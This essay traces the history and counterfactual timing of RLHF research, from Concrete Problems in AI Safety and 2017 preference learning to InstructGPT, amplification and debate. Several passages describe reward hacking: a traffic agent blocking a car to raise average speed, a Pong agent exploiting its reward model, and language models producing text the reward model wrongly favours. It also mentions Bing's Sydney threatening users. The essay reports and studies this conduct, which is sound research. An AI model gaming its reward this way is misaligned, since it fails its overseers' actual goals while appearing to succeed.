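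Two of the paper's authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which revises the list. It divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Distributional shift is now part of robustness, and safe exploration no longer has its own heading.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. Their example of unsafe exploration was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk, but American accident investigators put more weight on the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could check afterwards whether its test drivers had been paying attention, but rarely did. For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson, which a Texas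 cancer centre spent $62 million trying to turn into a medical adviser. Watson learned from guidelines and published studies because privacy law prevented it from using patient records, and its advice was often too general to use.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the paper's vocabulary is useful but leaves out the companies and people around the software. They are right about the accidents, but their criticism of the paper is only partly fair, because Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to faults in machine learning and named privacy, fairness and policy as separate subjects. The Uber case is also an odd test, since the paper uses "exploration" to mean trying out risky actions to learn from them, and the car was not doing that.

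Of the problems the paper describes, reward hacking has lasted best. In a later talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt described a traffic simulation in which the reward was the average speed of all the cars. A system capable enough at maximising this reward kept one car stopped on the slip road so that it wouldn't slow down the others. A less capable system would not have found this strategy, and Steinhardt argued that large language models have the same problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

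## Would agents have learned from human preferences without OpenAI?

The boat in CoastRunners went round in circles because the game's points were a poor measure of racing. In June 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents (programs that act in a game or a simulated world) without a written reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour.

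"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was the first demonstration that RLHF could work with modern neural networks. Several other groups were close to the same result, and one of them would probably have reached it by about 2019 if OpenAI had never existed.

### Training by comparison

The method uses two neural networks. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the reward model gives each moment of behaviour a score. Neither network knows anything about the task at first. Training then repeats four steps, which in practice all run at once:

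1. The agent acts, and the software records what it does.
2. The software shows a person two clips from these recordings, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people have made so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a higher score from the reward model, and the agent's new behaviour supplies the next clips.

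Nobody ever tells the reward model what score a clip deserves, so the researchers needed a way to get from choices to scores. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into ratings. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's scores for two clips, each added up over the whole clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

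If $R_1 = 2$ and $R_2 = 1$, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work the same way, and a one-point lead here equals about 174 Elo points.

The penalty in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In this example it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the scores more. People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better, so the full version assumes that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

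Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers, then asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random.

### What the agents learned

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a reward. They hid this reward from the agent, even blacking out the score on the Atari screen, and used it only to measure the results.

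On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons between clips nearly matched agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Agents trained on 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with more real reward, did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. For a robot called Ant, agents learned better from human answers than from simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

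The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but didn't match those trained on the real reward, even when the simulated judge made the comparisons instead of people.

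In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

These results are less solid than they look, because each one that used human feedback came from a single training run. The authors also gave the feedback themselves for the backflip and the other new behaviours, and for two of the eight standard robot tasks, so the evidence that untrained people can teach an agent comes from the other six robot tasks and the Atari games.

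In one test, when the simulated judge answered questions only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. It had found a weakness in the reward model, another case of reward hacking. People have to keep answering questions as the agent improves so that the reward model can learn about behaviour it hasn't seen before.

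### What earlier researchers had done

None of the four steps was new. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016. They say their own method follows the "same basic approach" as two papers by a group at the Université Paris-Sud.

The first of these was Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*. They were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a reward for it or demonstrate it. In their method, the robot shows the expert a new attempt, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of what the expert wants and chooses another attempt. They tested the method on two simulated problems, driving a weak car up a mountain and setting doses of a cancer drug, with a simple rule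 in place of the expert. It needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

Two years later, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues extended the method to allow for users who make mistakes, in *Programming by Feedback* (2014). The extended method learned to balance a pole on a cart after an average of two comparisons and to ride a simulated bicycle after 15. They also trained Nao, a small humanoid robot, on simple movements such as raising its hand. Except with Nao, each run took less than a minute on one ordinary processor.

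The idea of using short clips came from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012). The learner showed an expert two short runs from the same starting point, because short runs are easier to judge than whole attempts. It chose questions by looking for disagreement between likely policies, much as the 2017 researchers did with their three reward models. But the expert was automated and answered by comparing each run with a hand-designed target policy.

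Three things were new in 2017:

- Both the reward model and the policy were deep neural networks. In the work from Paris, the estimate of what the expert wanted was a weighted sum of a limited number of features. A sum like that can't learn what matters in an Atari game from the raw screen.
- People with no knowledge of the algorithm gave most of the answers. Wilson and colleagues had used none, and the Paris group had mostly relied on simulated users.
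- The researchers collected thousands of answers instead of dozens.

Christiano and colleagues could use neural networks because they collected about a hundred times as many answers as the Paris group, whose couple of dozen answers could only support a simple model. The Paris group had tried to ask as few questions as possible, while Christiano and colleagues tried to save people's time. Their comparisons took three to five seconds each on average, so the larger number of answers required less than ten times as much human work.

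This was a real advance, but not a very surprising one. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had already suggested that an expert might like or dislike an attempt because of certain fragments of it, and proposed learning preferences about fragments as a next step. By 2016, other researchers had started training neural networks to infer rewards from demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own work as part of that trend. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, also treats their work as an extension of earlier preference methods to deep reinforcement learning. The survey comes from the University of Texas at Austin, where a rival method began, but the description is fair.

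### Other groups in 2017

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had introduced that rival method, called TAMER, in 2009. A person rates the agent's behaviour as good or bad while it acts. A model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent takes whichever action the model rates highest. TAMER therefore had something very like a reward model eight years before OpenAI's experiment, but it worked only on simple tasks until 2017.

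In September 2017, three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added a deep network to TAMER. Nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching an agent to play Atari Bowling, a game the standard methods had failed at. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than the person who trained them.

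Deep TAMER had two weaknesses that clip comparisons avoid or reduce. First, a rating did not identify the action it referred to. In the bowling game, trainers tended to press the button two to four seconds after the throw, once the pins had fallen, so the researchers applied each rating to everything the agent had done in roughly the last four seconds. Second, the agent aimed only for the best immediate rating, so it depended on the trainer to recognise a good move straight away. The 2017 preference method uses reinforcement learning to maximise reward over time, so an agent can learn that an unremarkable move leads to more reward later.

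Warnell and colleagues cite the June paper, so they may have learned from it. But three months is a short time to build a system and test it on people, and they were extending an established local method. They would probably have published much the same paper without OpenAI's example.

Another approach, COACH, came out in January 2017. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people's ratings depend on how well the agent is already doing. A trainer might praise a beginner's clumsy attempt but ignore the same attempt once the agent is more skilled. COACH therefore treats a rating as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

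COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which rules it out for most Atari games. The agents in the preference experiments played for more than 900 hours (50 million steps at about 15 a second), and people saw less than 1% of that play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks, but that version also depends on live ratings.

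The closest academic work to Christiano's was at Berkeley. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, presented in July 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues also learned a reward from people's comparisons. Their program designed each pair of examples to rule out as many as possible of the rewards the person might have in mind. They tested it on simulated driving, with real people as judges. Like Christiano, they used comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviours, such as moving a robot arm with many joints, or to score them.

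Their reward was still a weighted sum of features they had chosen. But others at Berkeley, including Chelsea Finn and Pieter Abbeel, were already training neural networks as reward functions from demonstrations. Berkeley therefore had both halves of the 2017 result, and a single joint project could have combined them. Christiano was also finishing his doctorate there, so Berkeley isn't a fully independent rival to OpenAI.

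The delays in this table are guesses, based on what each group lacked in June 2017 and how quickly similar work moved afterwards.

| Group | What it still lacked | Likely time to a similar result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | A neural network for the reward, and harder tasks | One to two years |
| Warnell and colleagues | Comparisons of clips, and learning from delayed effects | One to two years |
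| MacGlashan and colleagues | Deep networks, and learning while nobody watches | Two years or more |
| Akrour and colleagues | Deep networks, and thousands of human answers | Two years or more |

Only one group had to succeed, so the wait for the first result would probably have been closer to one year than to three.

### Was computing power the obstacle?

OpenAI's computers made little difference. According to a footnote by Christiano and colleagues, one Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80, a graphics chip that had been on sale since 2014. The machine cost about $700 a month, or roughly $25 for the run. The 5,000 or so comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

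A university group could easily have paid $61. That figure excludes failed attempts and the researchers' salaries, but even 200 such runs would have needed only $5,000 of computing. People's time cost more than the computing, so a larger computer wouldn't have made the experiment much cheaper.

Warnell and colleagues disagree. They write that the preference method needs about 10 million steps of simulated experience while people give feedback, which is possible only with "extremely powerful hardware", whereas Deep TAMER runs on a consumer laptop. The preference method is too slow for a laptop, but a machine that anyone can rent for $25 a day is not extremely powerful. They object more convincingly that the method needs a simulator running in the background, which someone training a real robot may not have.

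In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and ran all their experiments on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card that Nvidia had launched in March 2017. Their tasks used measurements such as joint positions instead of images, so they needed less computation than Atari games, and repeating a result is easier than getting it first. Still, a graduate student in 2017 could have obtained the hardware for the robot experiments.

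### What else might have been missing?

The necessary algorithms were very recent. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used one that Schulman and others had published at Berkeley in 2015, and for Atari they used a version of one that DeepMind had published in 2016. Other researchers had only a year or two to try the experiment, so the fact that none did is weak evidence that they never would have.

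Skill was probably a bigger obstacle. Deep reinforcement learning was hard to get working in 2017, and most of the people who were good at it didn't study human feedback. OpenAI had people who could do both, but so did DeepMind and Berkeley. OpenAI also gave away some of the tools that other researchers needed. Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on an Atari game from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of standard test tasks, and used OpenAI's published code for the methods they compared it with.

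Somebody also had to organise the judging. The contractors signed up for shifts in a spreadsheet and followed written instructions for each task, and those who judged Atari had to play the game for five minutes first. One contractor who did not keep to the usual schedule caused a visible irregularity in the results for one robot. This work takes patience but no special resources, and Warnell and colleagues did something similar with their volunteers.

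Christiano's motive may have mattered most. While academic researchers mainly wanted to teach robots quickly and with little effort from the user, he wanted to find out whether people could supervise systems whose goals nobody could write down. He brought this aim to OpenAI, and it gave him a reason to spend months on a method few others thought practical. He needed a basic version before he could test anything more ambitious, such as amplification.

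### How much of it was DeepMind's?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had six authors. Leike, Miljan Martic and co-founder Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI. The sixth, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address in the version released in June. DeepMind (2017) placed him at OpenAI when it announced the work, but the later conference version lists him under Google Brain, with a footnote mark. He most likely did the research at OpenAI and then changed jobs. The contractors' instructions were to message "@tom" if the clips ran out, so he seems to have managed the judging from day to day.

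OpenAI and DeepMind shared the credit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm developed "in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team" and links to earlier research on human feedback. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, calls the experiments the first results of a joint project and mentions the company's own technical safety team. Neither describes how the work was divided. Christiano, the first author, remembers it as his project, so OpenAI's researchers probably led it.

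DeepMind could have done similar work alone. In 2016, Leike had co-written a workshop paper about agents that are penalized for observing their reward, a problem closely related to that of expensive human feedback. Two of the people thanked for reading drafts, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, were at DeepMind by then and had co-written a 2016 study of learning a reward from scores. DeepMind also had as much experience with Atari agents as anyone. It lacked only Christiano's plan, and it might have hired him.

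If OpenAI had not existed, Christiano would have finished his doctorate in 2017 and looked for another place to test an idea he had already published. At DeepMind he would have joined three of his eventual co-authors, and the paper might have come out within a few months of its actual date. At a university he could have afforded the computing, but he might have settled for simulated feedback, which was his plan until Amodei talked him out of it. He would also have needed someone to do Brown's work.

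Without Christiano, the delay would probably have been longer, perhaps one to two years. He wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". A critic replied that RLHF teams at organisations with no link to Christiano's would be more convincing evidence. The critic was thinking of language models, where such teams were hard to find. For games and robots, the researchers in Texas and the US Army laboratory come close to meeting this standard, although they used ratings instead of comparisons.

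Christiano argued that doing the work early let people start on the next problem, which for him was language models.

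## What did OpenAI's language models and compute add?

In mid-2017, when the Atari results were new, Christiano and Radford decided that their first language model prototype wasn't worth scaling up. Two years later, they were part of a larger OpenAI team that got the method to work on text. The method had changed little, but the language models had become much better.

The 2017 prototype used an LSTM, a type of network from the 1990s that processes text one piece at a time and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, which can access any earlier word directly. OpenAI trained its first transformer language model, GPT, in 2018 and announced GPT-2 in February 2019.

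The quality of the language model matters because a person's choice between two texts carries very little information. A model that already writes fluent English only has to learn from a few thousand of these choices which kind of English people want, while a weak model would also have to learn to write from them.

Irving had also arrived and built a bigger team by 2019, so comparing 2017 with 2019 doesn't isolate what the language models and compute added. Christiano had hoped to finish a language model version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic.

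### GPT-2, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They showed people the start of a passage with four possible continuations and asked them to choose the best one. The rest of the procedure was much the same as for the Atari agents, with one addition.

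A language model trained only to score well soon writes nonsense that the reward model happens to like. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the new model is twice as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer loses $0.69\beta$. Both of OpenAI's later projects kept this penalty, but it came from outside the company. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used it in 2017 to train a network that composed music.

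A set of 5,000 human choices was enough to retrain the model for simple changes of style. People preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful writing and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

The models did less well at summarising, even with 60,000 choices. They became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", mostly lifting whole sentences from the source. Labellers, who judged the summaries, preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly more. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so labellers in a hurry had reason to favour them. Ziegler's team agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices, but with the labellers on only about 40%. The researchers blamed the disappointing summaries on the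 quality of the labels, not the size of the model.

Universities could not download the same model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, until August 2019, a month before the paper came out. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because of worries about misuse, and until May outsiders had only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The team's published code can run only that version.

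A well-funded university group could have afforded this research. The paper gives no total for computing, but OpenAI's next project used 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip) for a model nearly nine times larger, so a run in 2019 probably cost thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands. If each of the 60,000 choices took a minute, labeling took 1,000 hours, which would cost $15,000 at $15 an hour.

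The engineering would have been harder to match. The team collected labels while the model was training, so a fault in one part could break the whole process. While the researchers slept one night, a programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluently but learned to produce only sexually explicit text, which the team had told labellers to rate very low.

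### Better summaries, 2020

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first improved the quality of the human labels. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, gave the labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time about which of two summaries was better, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train smaller GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

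People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, scored 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles well, although it had learned the task only from Reddit.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how much larger models helped. They trained reward models of different sizes on different numbers of comparisons and tested how well each predicted people's choices. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Over the full range they tested, an eightfold increase in data added about 3 points, and a roughly eightyfold increase in model size, from 160 million to 13 billion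 parameters, added about 11. Few institutions could have supplied that range of models in 2020.

In the acknowledgements, the team thanks four colleagues elsewhere at OpenAI for training and evaluating the underlying language models, at least six for computing infrastructure, and one, Scott Gray, for writing fast code for the graphics chips. A university group would have had to do all this itself or go without.

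OpenAI released its 1.3-billion-parameter models with the paper but withheld the 6.7-billion-parameter ones. A university group working at the same time would have had to start from a roughly equivalent model. The options included Google's T5, a transformer with up to 11 billion parameters published in October 2019, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released a month later. Renting a suitable graphics chip cost about $3 an hour, so the 320 GPU-days for the larger model would have cost about $23,000. Labelling took thousands of hours at about $15 an hour. Including failed runs, the project probably cost well over $100,000, which a large grant could cover but most university groups could not have spent on one paper.

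Even OpenAI found the labels expensive. Stiennon and colleagues would have liked to pay people to write an equal amount of high-quality summaries and train a model to imitate them, but this would have taken too much time and money. Their results therefore don't show whether comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing good ones.

Outsiders later repeated the work, though they had OpenAI's method to follow. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) closely reproduced the 2020 results with Pythia, a family of open models, on advanced chips belonging to the company Hugging Face. The task then became routine enough that *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used it to test a refinement of RLHF on open models with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

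### InstructGPT, 2022

The third project applied the method to GPT-3 itself and to whatever people asked it to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
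2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million.
3. Reinforcement learning followed, as in the two earlier projects, with the same kind of penalty.

Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text from the internet. They still preferred the smaller model's answers when the researchers put examples of good behaviour in GPT-3's prompt.

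This baseline is easily confused with another 175-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the contractors' written answers (supervised fine-tuning). Ouyang and colleagues scored each of the other models by how often labellers preferred its answers to the supervised model's. In *What just happened?*, Ngo mistakes the supervised model for the one that lost, and cites the result against Christiano's view that imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. A comparison between models of equal size is more relevant. Labellers preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the full-size supervised model about 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning did add something, although InstructGPT was also trained on extra human data.

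Barnes told Ngo that the small model's success was probably inflated because it had been trained on the preferences of the labellers who judged it. The researchers had checked for this by hiring a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data, and who preferred InstructGPT about as often. But both groups followed OpenAI's idea of a good answer, so the check only partly removes the worry.

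RLHF was cheap compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, where one is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, training it further on the written answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. At cloud prices of about $4 an hour for a chip that manages a tenth of a petaflop per second in practice, training GPT-3 would cost roughly $3.5 million and the reinforcement learning roughly $60,000.

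A university might have raised the $60,000, but it couldn't have obtained the model, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and never released it for download. Researchers elsewhere had no similar model of that size until May 2022, two months after the paper, when Meta began sharing a 175-billion-parameter model called OPT.

By June 2021, EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, had released open models with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's small InstructGPT model also had 1.3 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. A university could therefore have tried this combination nine months before the paper came out. It would also have needed the contractors, and 40 people working full time at $15 an hour cost $24,000 a week.

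It would also have lacked OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. About 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classifying text or answering questions, the tasks that make up most academic datasets. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on two public collections of such tasks, FLAN and T0, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. But contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, so another group could have started without customers.

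| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Human labels | 5,000 choices for a style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Answers to 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 |
| Computing for the reinforcement learning | No total reported | About 320 GPU-days | 60 petaflop/s-days |
| Could a university get the model? | Yes, from August 2019 | Only the 1.3-billion version, or a rough equivalent | Only at the smaller sizes |
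| Could it pay? | Yes, with a good grant | Only with a large grant | Probably not for the labels |

### Whose decision was it to build larger models?

OpenAI's language models were partly the work of the same researchers. According to *What just happened?*, Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for the first GPT, and Amodei then pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of his arguments was that safety research needed better models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips.

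Irving supported this strategy. He told another journalist, Sebastian Mallaby, that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company, so he benefited from models that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to build.

The researchers therefore helped create the models as well as using them, and Amodei deserves part of the credit. But the money came from OpenAI, including a billion dollars that Microsoft agreed to invest in July 2019, and no university could have offered Amodei anything close to that.

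### What other groups had done with text

None of this required a new idea. Ziegler and colleagues describe their work as "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation" and list several earlier attempts to train text systems on human feedback.

By 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler had put all the main parts together in machine translation. They trained a reward model on people's ratings of 800 translations and used it to improve a translation system by reinforcement learning. But 800 translations is a very small training set, and they had no general language model that could learn other tasks from the same kind of feedback.

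Florian Böhm and colleagues did the same for summaries in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's paper. They learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. People preferred the resulting system to one trained on ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that Böhm's group examined its learned reward in more detail than they did. But Böhm's group had far fewer labels, covered a single task and worked at a smaller scale.

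The work on dialogue was further from RLHF. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on implicit preferences, meaning signs that the user is enjoying the conversation, such as the mood of their replies. They didn't ask people to judge the answers, so the reward depended on the researchers' guesses about which signs matter. Sanghyun Yi and colleagues did learn rewards from people's judgements of a chatbot, but used them for a form of supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

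Unlike these groups, OpenAI had strong general-purpose language models and the money for tens of thousands of careful labels. Without OpenAI, somebody would probably have published a result like the 2019 one within a year, because Böhm and colleagues almost had. The 2020 result might have come a year or two later. Only a handful of companies could have produced the full-size InstructGPT, so when it appeared would have depended on whether one of them wanted to build it.

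### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

In early 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had published his defence of RLHF. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF was bound to come sooner or later. He said his team had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and that others would have had a reason to work on it once it did. His example was Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have done RLHF "or something else equally good" anyway. Christiano thought that if companies had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would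 have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

He did it early because he wanted to move on to amplification and debate, which build on it, and to steer people towards a clean and flexible method before they settled for a cruder one.

Habryka replied that nothing in the record suggested anyone else was about to do it. By the time of ChatGPT, he said, no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he discounted because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot with RLHF by then, but under Irving, so it doesn't count as independent either.

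Habryka also recalled that, in the years before ChatGPT, people working on RLHF had told him it might well not happen without them. He remembered Christiano doubting that RLHF could matter much commercially, because otherwise more people who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. If he was right, Christiano underestimated the value of RLHF because it had so few competitors working on it, and their absence also counts against the claim that competitors were bound to appear.

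Schulman is a poor example of an independent inventor because he worked at OpenAI and, as Habryka pointed out, was also motivated by safety. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT drew on InstructGPT and grew out of WebGPT, which Schulman was working on by 2021 with several researchers who had come to OpenAI to work on alignment. He could certainly have done the work, since he had led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in all three of OpenAI's papers. But we can't tell what he would have done at a company where nobody had tried RLHF on text.

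The two also disagreed about how much RLHF improved the product. Christiano cited two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second used reinforcement learning, and he thought the difference between them was modest. However, OpenAI had trained the first on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so this comparison doesn't show how a model would perform without human feedback.

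Habryka's example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney insulted and threatened some users, and it appeared to have had no RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. Neither side knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so this example is weaker evidence than the 73% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model.

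Ngo sides with Habryka and cites a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about his company's own chatbot. Hassabis, one of the few people who could have ordered the work outside OpenAI, had expected RLHF to fail "because just using RL seemed too easy". His staff proved him wrong, and he came to think that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

Christiano is very likely right that RLHF would have come "sooner or later," but that could mean a delay of five years. Habryka's evidence makes a delay more likely but gives little indication of its length, because so few companies had models large enough to try RLHF. Researchers at Google, one of those companies, had already built FLAN, one of the two collections that lost to InstructGPT, to teach language models to follow instructions from examples. If examples had kept producing worse assistants than customers wanted, Google would have had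 good reason to try human comparisons next. A delay of one to three years in applying RLHF to a large model seems more plausible than a few months or never.

### Was there any use for a head start?

Christiano raised an objection to his own case for starting early. He had expected debate and splitting hard questions into parts to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but his estimate was too low by a factor of about 100. Curie has about 6.7 billion parameters, according to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), so the right size would have been around 670 billion, almost four times the size of GPT-3.

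*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* gives a small example of the same problem. Its experiment tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence after reading feedback that explained what was wrong. The two smallest versions of GPT-3 succeeded about 1% of the time, the next largest, Curie, 9%, and the full model 39%. A researcher who tested the idea only on Curie might have given up on it.

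Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models, so Christiano conceded that safety researchers could have let others do RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models. Starting early gave them practice with human feedback and a method that worked for existing products, but it did not bring quick progress on harder problems, which was his main reason for starting early. When that progress depended on larger models, the people who built those models had more control over its timing than the people who already had RLHF working.

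### Adoption after ChatGPT

RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT succeeded. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Meta published Llama 2, a family of open models whose chat versions were trained using more than a million human comparisons. Meta's team wasn't an offshoot of Christiano's or Irving's, so it was the kind of team Habryka had asked for. Its work showed that a large company could implement RLHF without hiring the people who had developed it.

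But Meta's researchers could read the InstructGPT paper and see how popular ChatGPT was, so their success is weak evidence that they would have tried RLHF on their own. The same is true of every company that adopted it after 2022. Any evidence that others would have found the method without OpenAI has to come from the small academic projects of 2018 and 2019, whose researchers had the method but lacked language models like OpenAI's.

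## Did amplification and debate need OpenAI?

Christiano hoped to build two methods, amplification and debate, on top of RLHF. Amplification did not need OpenAI. He had published most of the idea before he joined the company full-time, and a university could have afforded the experiment he ran at OpenAI in 2018. Debate probably depended more on OpenAI, because Irving developed it in conversation with Christiano, and the two were colleagues there from mid-2017. Neither method made much use of the company's computers or language models before 2021.

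### Christiano's blog posts, 2014 to 2016

Christiano was doing substantial alignment research by 2013, according to *What just happened?*. Over the next three years he published the component ideas of amplification on his blog.

| Date | Post | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | *Approval-directed agents* | The AI takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after careful thought. A companion post adds that a weak AI with plenty of time could oversee one slightly stronger than itself |
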